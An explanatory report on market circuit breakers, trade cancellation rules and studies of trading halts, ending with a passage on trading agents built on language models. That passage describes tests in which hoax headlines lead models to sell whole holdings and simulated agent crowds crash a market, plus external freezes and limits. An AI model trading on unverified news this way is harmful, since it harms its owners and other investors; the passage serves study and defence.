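The BIS report was more cautious because the pause followed two seconds of very large price moves, which could have driven market makers away by themselves. It could not separate the two effects. Option hedging was another possible explanation. Banks that had sold currency options needed to sell more pounds as the rate fell, and data from 12 large dealers showed that potential selling pressure was greatest as the pound passed $1.24, the same price at which the pause occurred. The dealers' hedges and clients' orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion during the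 fall, while only about £2 billion traded on the two main venues in the surrounding ten minutes.

*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, 2018) still found it difficult to judge how much the futures pause had mattered. UK regulatory data later showed that dealers leaving the market had amplified the fall (FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*), but not why they left. The pound was already falling fast before the pause, which probably made conditions worse for firms that relied on futures.

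Pausing both markets together would be hard because currency trading is spread over 60 or 70 electronic platforms in many countries, and no rule requires them to have circuit breakers. Stock exchanges have a formal procedure for cancelling or repricing trades, but the currency market had no common authority to do this afterwards. Some banks and clients agreed between themselves to cancel trades or change the price, while others relied on their contracts.

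### Who can cancel a trade, and when

A clearly erroneous trade is one so far from the prevailing price that exchange rules allow officials to cancel it. If they cancel it, the buyer returns the shares and gets the money back.

In the US, the exchange where a trade took place decides whether to cancel it. FINRA decides for trades made away from exchanges and generally follows the exchanges' decisions on similar trades. If one exchange cancels similar trades and another doesn't, FINRA lets the off-exchange trades stand. FINRA officers can act without waiting for a complaint. They should normally decide within 30 minutes of learning about the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, before trading starts the next day, under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*.

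The rule measures the error from the last trade before the suspect one. How large it has to be depends on the price, the time of day and the number of securities affected:

| Situation | Regular hours, if LULD doesn't cover the stock | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Price above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Price above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
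| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, officials cancel fewer trades when more stocks are affected, which may seem backwards. They can cancel a trade if a $60 stock trades 10% too low at 6 p.m., but if 20 stocks do so within five minutes, the trades stand. This is because a large event can involve thousands of trades, and reviewing each one would leave firms unsure of what they own while prices are still moving.

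For most stocks during regular hours, LULD's bands have largely replaced these thresholds. In a filing published by Justia (2022), NYSE Arca proposed limiting reviews of trades made while the bands apply, and FINRA's rule now works this way. Officials can cancel such a trade only in a few situations, such as when the bands were unavailable, a technical fault let the trade through outside them, or trading in the stock had already halted. A trade inside the bands is final even if it resulted from a typing error.

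### Four episodes compared

The exchanges had more discretion over cancelling trades on 6 May 2010. They chose the 60% cut-off only after the crash, so nobody buying that afternoon could have known it. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* describes how the exchanges and FINRA then amended their rules, replacing much of that discretion with fixed percentages.

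The Knight Capital failure of August 2012 tested the new approach. Knight had traded 154 stocks by mistake, so the 30% threshold for large events applied. Few of its trades were at prices that far from the reference price, so the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

The two more recent cases began with faults in the market's own systems. On 24 January 2023, an error involving the NYSE's backup system caused the exchange to skip the opening auctions in many stocks, including Walmart and McDonald's. Trading in these stocks began without the single price an auction normally sets, and some prices swung wildly. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the public data system disrupted the LULD bands, and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10.

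| Episode | Trades cancelled | Trades that stood |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | More than 20,000, at least 60% from the 2:40 p.m. price | Trades less than 60% away |
| Knight, 1 August 2012 | Trades in six stocks, at least 30% from the opening price | Nearly all of more than 4 million |
| NYSE, 24 January 2023 | More than 4,000, in about 250 stocks | Trades outside the affected group |
| NYSE, 3 June 2024 | Berkshire trades at or below about $603,700 | Purchases at inflated prices after the halt |

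Officials were more willing to cancel trades when the exchange or the data system was at fault than when a trading firm was. Fairness partly explains this. The investors who traded in 2023 had relied on an auction that never took place, whereas Knight's trading partners had accepted valid orders in a working market. Cancelling Knight's trades would also have shifted much of its loss to those partners and rewarded the firm for weak controls.

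### What a cancellation can't repair

Cancelling a trade doesn't reverse the other trades that depended on it. Suppose a market maker buys $1 million of an ETF during a crash and sells $1 million of index futures as a hedge. If the market then rises 5%, the gain on the ETF roughly offsets the loss on the futures. But if the stock exchange cancels the ETF purchase, the futures sale still stands, because it took place on another exchange under other rules. The market maker, who bought when others wouldn't, is left with a $50,000 loss on the futures.

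A cut-off also treats similar investors differently. Suppose two investors held a $40 stock on 6 May 2010, with stop orders that sold automatically as the price collapsed. The 60% cut-off is $16. The first investor sells at $15.90, so the exchange cancels the trade and the investor still owns a stock that soon recovers to nearly $40. The second sells at $16.50, so the trade stands and the investor loses $23.50 a share, despite getting a better price than the first. Any fixed cut-off has this effect, and moving it to 50% would only change which investors fall just inside it.

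People who weren't party to the trade will also have acted on the false price. In the sterling market, some options expired or came into force if the pound touched a set level. An option set to expire at $1.15 would be worthless if the trade at $1.1491 counted and possibly valuable if it didn't. Other platforms reported even lower prices, and there was no official low. Dealers told the BIS that they avoided agreeing on one among themselves because they feared breaking competition rules.

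The Berkshire fault shows how far the effects of such decisions can spread. During the nearly two-hour halt, some customers of the firm Interactive Brokers sent market orders to buy, apparently hoping to pay about $185. When trading restarted, those orders bought at whatever price sellers asked, and the shares briefly traded above $740,000. The earlier trades near $185 that had attracted the customers were cancelled, but the exchanges refused to cancel the customers' purchases. Interactive Brokers covered much of the cost and reported a loss of about $48 million.

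### The case for letting trades stand

These problems are reasons to strictly limit cancellations. Buyers may stay out of a crashing market, as on 6 May 2010, if they don't know which trades will stand.

Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that they held back on 24 August 2015 because their trades might be cancelled, a risk they priced into their trading whenever prices became disorderly. The exchanges cancelled very few trades that day, so the possibility of cancellation was enough to discourage some market makers. The SEC accepted the same reasoning in 2019, when it argued that preventing erroneous trades would improve liquidity because firms could be sure their trades would stand and wouldn't have to unwind hedges at a loss.

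The evidence that certainty brings in buyers is mostly testimony. The firms that asked for certainty would profit from it, and they gave many other reasons for withdrawing on 24 August, including paused futures, restrictions on short selling and their own risk limits. Cancellation figures are also inconclusive. The exchanges found that days with six or more cancelled trades in one stock became rarer after LULD began. Another analysis found more cancellations in smaller companies' stocks, though the SEC thought faulty reference prices might explain that result.

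Letting trades stand is easier to defend now than in 2010, because price bands limit losses beforehand. When a $40 stock has a 5% band, a stop order can't sell below $38 until the reference price moves. The second investor had no such limit in 2010, and the sale at $16.50 stood. The bands offer less protection in a slow fall, because the reference price falls too and every sale is final.

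## Judging whether a halt helped

A market that calms down after a halt might have done so anyway. This applies to CME's pause in May 2010 and the US halts of March 2020. Researchers have estimated what would have happened without a halt in several ways, and their results differ. Pauses seem to have raised volatility and trading costs on Nasdaq and lowered both in Tokyo.

### Two misleading comparisons

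Suppose 100 stocks each fall 5% in a few minutes, and 60 would regain half the loss within ten minutes without intervention. The exchange halts all 100, and 63 recover. The halts added only three recoveries, but an official who looks only at the halted stocks sees a success rate of 63%.

Comparing halted stocks with stocks that kept trading can make a halt look harmful, because the halted stocks usually had bigger news and so stay more volatile afterwards. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) found that paused stocks in their Tokyo data were more volatile than others in the half hour after trading began. Once they corrected for troubled stocks being more likely to pause, they found that a pause reduced volatility by about 31%.

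### What to measure

No single number shows whether a halt worked, and each of the usual measures has a weakness.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | How much the price moves around | It drops to almost nothing when nobody trades |
| Spread | The cost of trading immediately | A narrow spread may apply to only a few shares |
| Depth (shares waiting near the best price) | How large an order the market can absorb | Traders can cancel the orders before anyone uses them |
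| Price reversal | How much of the original move the price takes back | Later news can also reverse a price |
| Trading on other venues | Whether the halt moved trading elsewhere | Low volume may mean that traders chose to wait or that they couldn't trade |

Researchers also test price discovery, the process by which a market arrives at a price that reflects what people know. One method compares the price change so far with the change once the price has settled:

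eventual price change = β × price change so far

If a $50 stock has fallen 8% to $46 and later settles at $45, the eventual fall is 10%. β is 10% divided by 8%, or 1.25, which means the price had further to fall. If the stock settles at $47 instead, the eventual fall is 6% and β is 0.75, which means the price had fallen too far. Researchers estimate β across many events, and a value close to 1 means the price was about right on average.

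### Finding a fair comparison

The best comparison group would contain moves of the same size, speed and cause, in similar stocks, that escaped a halt by chance. The effect of the halt is then the difference between two changes:

effect = change in halted stocks − change in comparison group

Near misses, such as a 9% fall when the trigger is 10%, come close to this ideal. But researchers can identify them only if they know the trigger, and many European venues keep theirs secret. Traders may also have changed their behaviour as the price approached the trigger.

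Similar stocks in the same industry are easier to find, but the halt may affect them too. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) rejected this comparison in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study of EU halts for ESMA, because they saw signs that trading spilled over from halted stocks into related ones.

Sometimes the data offer no good comparison. Brugler and Linton's *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* used differences in the length of the auctions that followed halts in July and August 2011. According to the Keynes Fund, which supported the research, the researchers originally planned to measure the effect on the halted stock itself, but the data didn't allow it. They focused on other stocks instead, and found evidence that halts helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading.

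### Nasdaq before and after pauses existed

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compares trading pauses with earlier price moves that might have triggered one. Those moves came from the period before the crash of May 2010, when US exchanges had no automatic pauses for single stocks.

One study started with 1,513 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 and kept the 195 that had enough trading on both sides and no other pause within two hours. For comparison, it used 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010 when the same stocks had moved more than 5% in five minutes, an average of nine for each pause.

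After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as in the comparison group for around 30 minutes, and spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) kept the main conclusion that pauses cause extra volatility instead of calming the market.

The pauses helped some prices settle. The researchers estimated the price during each pause by matching the waiting buy and sell orders on paper. When a stock jumped without a pause, its price stayed too low for more than three minutes. With a pause, the estimated price was about right after one minute. After falls, prices were about right almost immediately with or without a pause. The clearest benefit came when prices were rising, although halts are usually meant mainly to contain a crash. The test left out 37 pauses after which the price didn't settle within an hour.

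Traders took the pauses seriously, cancelling only about 70% of the limit orders they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80% normally. The balance of waiting orders also shifted against the original price move, towards buying after falls and selling after rises. Because the implied price settled early in the pause, the researchers suggested that shorter pauses might work just as well.

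The weakest part of the study is the match between the two groups. The researchers matched price moves by stock and direction, but a comparison move had to exceed only 5%, while a pause generally required a 10% move under the rule in force until 2013. If the paused moves were larger, more volatility would probably have followed them even without a pause.

Volatility was also already higher than in the comparison group half an hour before the pauses began, and spreads were about 10% wider 45 minutes before. The researchers attribute this gap to the magnet effect, but the two groups could equally have differed from the start. That second explanation is plausible for at least the earliest part of the gap, because a 5% or 10% move is hard to foresee 45 minutes ahead.

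### Tokyo's chance differences

Kasahara and Yamada studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2014 to March 2021 and avoided comparing different periods. Roughly 9% of their about 873,000 daily observations included a pause at the morning opening.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange delays a stock's opening if the waiting orders would produce a price too far from the previous close. The exchange widens the permitted range every three minutes, and the stock opens once the price falls within it. Half of the pauses last three minutes or less. On 13 March 2020, during the pandemic sell-off, the waiting orders for Toyota would have produced an opening price of ¥5,850, down from ¥6,309. Buyers arrived during the pause, and the stock opened nine minutes late at ¥5,926, recovering about a sixth of the indicated fall.

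The limits are fixed amounts in yen, which creates something close to a natural experiment. If the limit is ¥30 for both a ¥1,000 share and a ¥1,500 share, it is 3% of the first price and 2% of the second, so a 2.5% overnight fall pauses trading in the second share but not the first. Kasahara and Yamada used such differences, which have little to do with the companies' prospects, to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the news.

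Besides the 31% drop in volatility, they found that a pause narrowed the spread over the first half hour by 7.6 basis points (0.076% of the share price), or about ¥1.5 on a ¥2,000 share. On average, the price reversed about 14% of its initial move during a pause. According to order records, this happened because traders placed new limit orders against the move, many at prices attractive enough to push the opening price back.

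The pause didn't make the opening price measurably more accurate. At 9 a.m. the implied prices of paused stocks were less reliable than other stocks' prices, possibly because traders were holding back their orders. By the time the paused stocks opened, the difference had disappeared.

These results apply to mild shocks. They come mainly from stocks that would have paused under a slightly tighter limit but not under a slightly looser one, and most limits were between 1.5% and 3%. Pauses helped least in conditions resembling a crash: after overnight falls, after large market-wide moves, and in stocks that had been very volatile the day before.

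The measurement may also make the pauses look slightly more effective than they were. Each stock's half hour began when it opened, so a paused stock's half hour started a few minutes later, when the early-morning volatility had begun to fade. The researchers also excluded stocks that paused again within the half hour. But a much weaker effect on volatility still appeared in half hours that began 90 minutes after the opening, so these choices probably don't explain the whole effect.

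### What happened on venues that stayed open

The European studies have no comparison group for volatility and spreads, so they are weaker evidence on whether halts calm a market. They are more useful for showing what happens elsewhere when one exchange stops trading.

The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* studies halts on the London Stock Exchange, which stop trading in a share for a five-minute auction. For companies in the FTSE 100 index, the dynamic collar was 3% and the static collar 8%. The exchange had 20,349 halts between January 2014 and June 2015. The analysts chose 51 of them, all involving sudden falls in the share prices of large or medium-sized companies, and left out halts near the opening or close and those caused by news.

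Other venues could stay open during the auctions, but little trading moved to them. Dark pools, which hide waiting orders and take their prices from the main exchange, effectively stopped because they had no price to copy. When the auction ended, spreads widened sharply and then quickly returned to normal, while depth recovered immediately.

The FCA also found that high-frequency firms bought during the falls and after trading resumed, while large investment banks sold, perhaps sometimes on behalf of other high-frequency firms. In the French falls that Bellia and colleagues studied, by contrast, high-frequency market makers joined the selling when many stocks fell together. The FCA's sample excluded falls caused by news, which are the riskiest to buy into, so buying was less risky for the high-frequency firms it studied. Prices are also more likely to recover quickly after falls not caused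 by news, with or without a halt.

Guillaumie and colleagues found a similar pattern across 20 European venues between April and December 2016. When a stock's main exchange halted, the typical spread on venues that stayed open rose from 40 basis points to 110. Traders there cancelled more than twice as many orders as they placed, and volatility fell by about 70%. The researchers called this a "hidden" circuit breaker. The low volatility was a sign that people had stopped trading, and anyone who needed to sell during the halt would have paid heavily.

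When a smaller venue halted, the main exchange carried on almost normally and received 28% more orders. Coordinating a halt across venues therefore seems to matter less when the smaller venue stops. Europe's main exchanges can partly stop a market by themselves, because traders elsewhere wait for their prices. That may not be true in the US, where trading in the same stock is spread over many large exchanges.

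For the halted stocks, the researchers compared the ten minutes before and after each of 4,250 halts. Volatility was slightly lower afterwards, but only once trading had been open for several minutes. The spread was 3.4 basis points wider than before the halt over the first two minutes, and 0.8 wider over the full ten. The fall in volatility is weak evidence that the halts helped, because a halt starts when volatility is unusually high and it would probably have fallen anyway.

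On the day after the UK voted to leave the EU in June 2016, spreads were 33 basis points narrower on average after trading halts than before them. Halts may work differently in a panic, but spreads that were already extremely wide also had more room to shrink, so the starting point matters when comparing spreads before and after a halt.

The study compared price discovery in auctions after halts with price discovery in scheduled midday auctions. Of the price change that could not be predicted from earlier trading, 34% took place in the auction after a halt, compared with 12% in a midday auction. This suggests that the halts helped prices adjust, although there is usually less news for prices to reflect in a midday auction.

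### Markets in a laboratory

Researchers can run the same market with and without halts by creating it themselves. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) recruited 72 people, mostly master's students, and divided them into nine markets of eight. The participants traded certificates that each paid three dividends, averaging $15 in total, and kept a tenth of their profits.

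Three markets had no halts. In another three, a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three, it could end the three-minute trading period early. In some periods, two traders received private information about the dividends.

The halts made no significant difference to how far prices were from the certificates' expected value. Private information mattered much more. Prices were off by about 21% on average when two traders knew more than the rest, compared with 6% and 11% in the other periods.

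The threat of closure made participants trade nearly 40% faster than in markets without halts, after adjusting for the time each market was open. One participant facing closure tried to "get that first trade in ASAP". The threat of a 30-second halt had almost no effect on speed. The rush before closure fits China's experience in 2016, when prices fell fastest just before the market closed for the day.

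The follow-up experiment *Circuit Breakers With Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2002) left traders unsure whether anyone had private information. Some wrongly assumed that others did, which pushed prices away from their true value. Halts again served no useful purpose.

In *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2020) studied participants who feared that they might suddenly need cash and who gradually received news about the true situation. They found that halts could leave participants better off when the news was reliable, because they had time to learn from it, but could make their trading decisions worse when the news was poor.

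Laboratory experiments can compare markets with and without halts, but a few students calling out prices can't reproduce programs that cancel thousands of orders in a second. Halts were also far more common in the experiments than in real markets. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to the threat of a halt than of how large the effect would be on a modern exchange.

### Why the answers differ

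The studies of real exchanges disagree most about trading conditions after a halt.

| Study | Compared with | Volatility afterwards | Spread afterwards | Price discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath, Nasdaq | Similar moves before the rule existed | About double for 30 minutes | 20% wider for an hour | Faster after rises, little change after falls |
| Kasahara and Yamada, Tokyo | Stocks with slightly different triggers | 31% lower over 30 minutes | 7.6 basis points narrower | No clear change by the opening |
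| Guillaumie and colleagues, EU | The ten minutes before the halt | Slightly lower | Slightly wider | Better than in midday auctions |
| FCA, London | The hour before the halt | Brief spike | Wider, then quickly normal | Not tested |

The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies could both be right because they measured different effects. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market with a pause rule to one without, so their results include any change in behaviour before a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compared stocks under the same rule, so their results cover only the effect of the pause itself. Suppose volatility after a sharp move is 100 without any rule, and fear of a pause raises it to 140. If a pause then lowers it to 120, the pause has reduced volatility by 14%, but volatility is still 20% higher than it would be without the rule.

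That can't be the whole explanation, because other research suggests that having a rule can reduce extreme moves. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a study by Brogaard and Roshak, who took advantage of US regulators introducing pauses for some groups of stocks before others. Extreme moves became rarer and less severe where the rule applied. But Hautsch and Horvath note that the same study also found that prices responded too little to news.

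The design of the pauses probably matters too. A Tokyo pause starts after a small price move, usually before the day's first trade, and ends as soon as enough orders arrive on the other side. A US pause interrupts trading after a much larger move and lasts at least five minutes. European auctions fall between the two, with tighter triggers than US pauses but a set minimum length. A short pause that ends when buyers appear should do less harm than one that keeps willing buyers and sellers waiting.

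Kasahara and Yamada also note that US pauses mostly affect small, thinly traded stocks, while their own sample consists of large companies. This difference in company size explains less of the disagreement than it seems to, because Hautsch and Horvath excluded pauses with too little trading and ended up with slightly more large companies than the market as a whole. Kasahara and Yamada accept that neither study can show how much of the disagreement comes from method and how much from design.

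The Nasdaq results are also old. They end in 2014, before the 2017 changes to reopening auctions, which may have reduced the volatility that follows a pause. US stocks had more than 10,000 pauses in 2025, enough to repeat the study under the current rules.

Even if pauses still widen spreads, they may be worth the cost. Suppose a $50 stock normally has a 10-cent spread, and a pause widens it to 12 cents for an hour. Each trader pays about one cent more per share, or $10,000 if a million shares change hands. The pause would save sellers the same amount if it stopped 10,000 shares from trading $1 too low. Higher volatility is harder to judge, because a price is also volatile when it moves quickly to the right level.

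### Reviewing one halt

Suppose a $40 stock falls 6% in half an hour, and the exchange halts it for five minutes. To judge whether the halt helped, the exchange finds 20 recent falls in similar stocks that stopped just short of the trigger. The table shows their average price, adjusted to the same starting price.

| Time | Halted stock: price | Halted stock: spread | Near misses: price | Near misses: spread |
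|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes before the low | $40.00 | 4 cents | $40.00 | 4 cents |
| At the low | $37.60 | 16 cents | $37.70 | 15 cents |
| 10 minutes after the low | $38.50 | 12 cents | $38.30 | 9 cents |
| 60 minutes after the low | $38.80 | 6 cents | $38.75 | 5 cents |

The halted stock regained 90 cents within ten minutes, while the near misses regained 60 cents without a halt, so the best estimate of the halt's effect is 30 cents. That estimate is uncertain. If seven of the 20 near misses regained 90 cents or more, a recovery of this size is common without a halt.

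In the ten minutes after the low, the spread narrowed by four cents with the halt and by six cents in the near misses, so the halt may have left it two cents wider than it would have been. Without the near misses for comparison, the four-cent narrowing would look like an improvement. After an hour, both spreads had narrowed by ten cents from their widest point, so there is no sign of a lasting effect.

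The exchange can therefore report that the price recovered somewhat faster than usual and the spread recovered somewhat more slowly, but not that the halt caused either difference. The table also can't show whether traders sold early because they expected a halt, since traders in the near misses were under the same rule and may have sold early for the same reason.

More halts would give a firmer answer. Suppose ten-minute recoveries typically vary by about 60 cents around their average. A 30-cent difference in one stock could easily be chance. With 50 halts and 1,000 near misses, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 cents either way, and a 30-cent difference would be hard to dismiss as chance. The 50 halts would have to come from many different days to count as separate tests.

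## Controls for trading agents built on language models

Research on past halts covers markets in which people and conventional algorithms traded. By 2026, retail investors could also let an agent built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trade for them. The agent reads prices, news and plain-English instructions, decides whether to buy or sell, and can send the order itself.

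### Slow traders that read the news

An ordinary execution algorithm follows rules that people wrote, such as selling 9% of the volume traded. Someone can read them and work out what the program will do if the price falls by 4%. A language model has no such rules to read, so its owner has to test it on many examples and count how often it gives each answer.

These agents can also be slow. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular free design in which several models act as analysts, risk managers and a trader. Even its fastest setup took more than four minutes to reach a decision, long enough for at least 160 of the price jumps that Henrichs and colleagues studied to happen one after another.

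Most trading agents built on language models read news as well as prices. A program that uses only prices reacts to a false report after other trades have moved the price, but a language-model agent can sell in response to the report itself. If thousands of agents share a model and a news feed, they may all sell in response to the same report.

Agents might make prices steadier in normal conditions. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded close to an asset's underlying value and showed little tendency to form bubbles. But their strategies varied less than people's, so when one agent makes a mistake, others are more likely to make it too.

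### How widely people use them

The US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to Robinhood (2026). Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

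On 29 September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app for people with no technical skills. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Roberts also wrote that existing agents made nearly 30 million transactions a day, whereas Robinhood counted almost 30 million uses of its tools. Those tools also supply market data, so the number of trades could be far smaller.

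A Robinhood agent can spend only the money in a separate account. By default, the customer has to approve each trade, but can turn this setting off. The company also plans a feature that repeats an instruction around the clock. An agent that needs approval for every trade would be of little use while the customer is asleep, so customers who want overnight trading have a reason to turn approval off.

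Professional firms seem more cautious. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*).

### Fifteen designs without an independent stop

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 trading agents described in papers from 2023 to 2026. They rated each design on how well it could anticipate a crash, react to one, limit losses and recover, and on its protection against manipulation. No design earned full marks on any of the four crash measures, and 39 of the 60 ratings on those measures were zero.

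No paper described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model to respond, which is a serious gap if the model takes four minutes. None described both recording where news came from and checking it against a second source, although 14 of the 15 designs used news as input. Twelve designs used models from the GPT-4 family.

Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model. The code for one, QuantAgent, lacked both the risk-monitoring agent and the stop-loss that its paper described.

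The ratings show what the designers wrote down, so they are weaker evidence about commercial products. None of the published code could send an order to a broker. Anyone who connected it to a real account would add software, perhaps including better controls, and the broker's order limits would apply.

### What three models did with false news

The researchers next tested how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade. Each model received the recent prices of a stock and the details of a 300-share holding, and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the stock, the recent price change and whether the holding had lost money. Half the cases included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

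They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In one, from 2000, a false press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

| What the model read | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
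| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC headline, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Luna usually held after the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, and most of its answers said the news needed confirmation. But it did not apply the same caution to the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

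A model may be able to reject an old hoax without being good at spotting new ones. When Gemini saw the original 2013 tweet, which named Barack Obama, it sold only 28% of the time and often identified the tweet as the famous hack. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time.

Without any news, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen by 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but it often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares.

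### How 400 agents crashed a simulated market

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock with an underlying value of $100 to see how these decisions would affect prices. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, following the choices the real models had made in the tests. The agents' decision times were staggered.

Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of the fall. Under steady selling, the price therefore settles roughly where these buyers can keep up:

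fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

The researchers tested three shocks. The first was the false SEC headline, which by itself lowered the price by only 0.1%. In the second, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. In the third, modelled on the May 2010 crash, a program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2% before any agents joined in.

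After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs, and 200 agents did so in 92%. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. The average fall with 400 agents was about 9.6%.

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares, the same number the selling program sold with much less damage, but the agents sold theirs in about four minutes instead of ten. If the 14 in 15 agents that received the headline had sold at an even pace, the formula would give a fall of nearly $6. The rest of the fall probably came from bunching, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and the simulated market became thinner as prices grew more volatile.

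The agents could also worsen a crash without any false news. In a simulated crash modelled on the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents sold as the price dropped and deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. When they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9% because they joined the selling sooner, before the other traders had absorbed it.

### Why LULD missed the headline crash

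The researchers added LULD's 5% price bands and five-minute pauses to the market. In 300 runs of the headline test with 200 or 400 agents, LULD never paused trading. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the average price that sets the bands fell along with the market. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%. Over four minutes, that is about 2% a minute, close to the slowest steady fall that can reach a 5% band.

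LULD did better against the larger shock. In the crash modelled on 2010, it paused trading about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, which was still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents.

### Three controls outside the model

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls that act on the agents instead of the whole market:

- An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds, without consulting the model.
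- Hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding.
- A second-source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until another source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall in each test with 400 agents. It leaves out Luna's results for the two selling shocks, because Luna did not trade on price changes and so never made those falls worse.

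| Controls | False headline, any model | Selling program, DeepSeek | Selling program, Gemini | 2010-style crash, DeepSeek | 2010-style crash, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.5–9.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
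| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The second-source check worked perfectly against the false headline because the researchers assumed that no other source would repeat it. In reality, one news outlet may copy another. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. The check also didn't help with the other two shocks, in which the agents were reacting to real prices.

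The freeze was the most effective single control, partly because it was so sensitive. It triggered when the price fell by more than three standard deviations of its normal 60-second movement. The simulation's settings suggest a fall of only about 0.2%, compared with LULD's 5%. An exchange could hardly halt a stock for everyone after such a small move, but a broker could more easily justify freezing its customers' agents because other traders would carry on.

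Even so, the agents' own trades sometimes triggered the freeze when nothing was wrong:

| 400 agents in a calm hour | False halts, normal trigger | Minutes frozen | False halts, looser trigger | Minutes frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 24 | 1.5 | 15 |

The looser trigger, set at five standard deviations, still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents when combined with the hard limits. Either trigger would heavily restrict Gemini agents, freezing them for at least 15 minutes of a calm hour. With the normal trigger and hard limits, Gemini agents traded less than half as much as before, partly because the 300-share cap stopped them from buying more.

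### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

The hard limits stop an agent from trading but leave it with its shares. Many investors instead use a stop order, or stop-loss. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading stop with a 3% stop-loss, the price collapsed by more than half after 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

Each sale pushed the price lower and triggered other agents' stop-losses. In the simulation, every share sold lowered the price by at least $0.0004. If all 400 agents sold at the same moment, the price would fall by at least:

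400 agents × 300 shares × $0.0004 = $48

The freeze couldn't prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The pattern resembles the portfolio insurers' selling in October 1987.

One experiment tested whether stopping an agent traps its owner in a falling stock, using a true news story that lowered the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

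That test compares a market in which most agents sell with one in which they all stop. An investor whose agent sold early while the others held could still come out ahead. Each customer therefore has a reason to choose a stop-loss, even though the group would be better off if nobody used one. If brokers leave the choice to customers, many will probably choose stop-losses, which caused the collapses.

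### How far to trust the simulation

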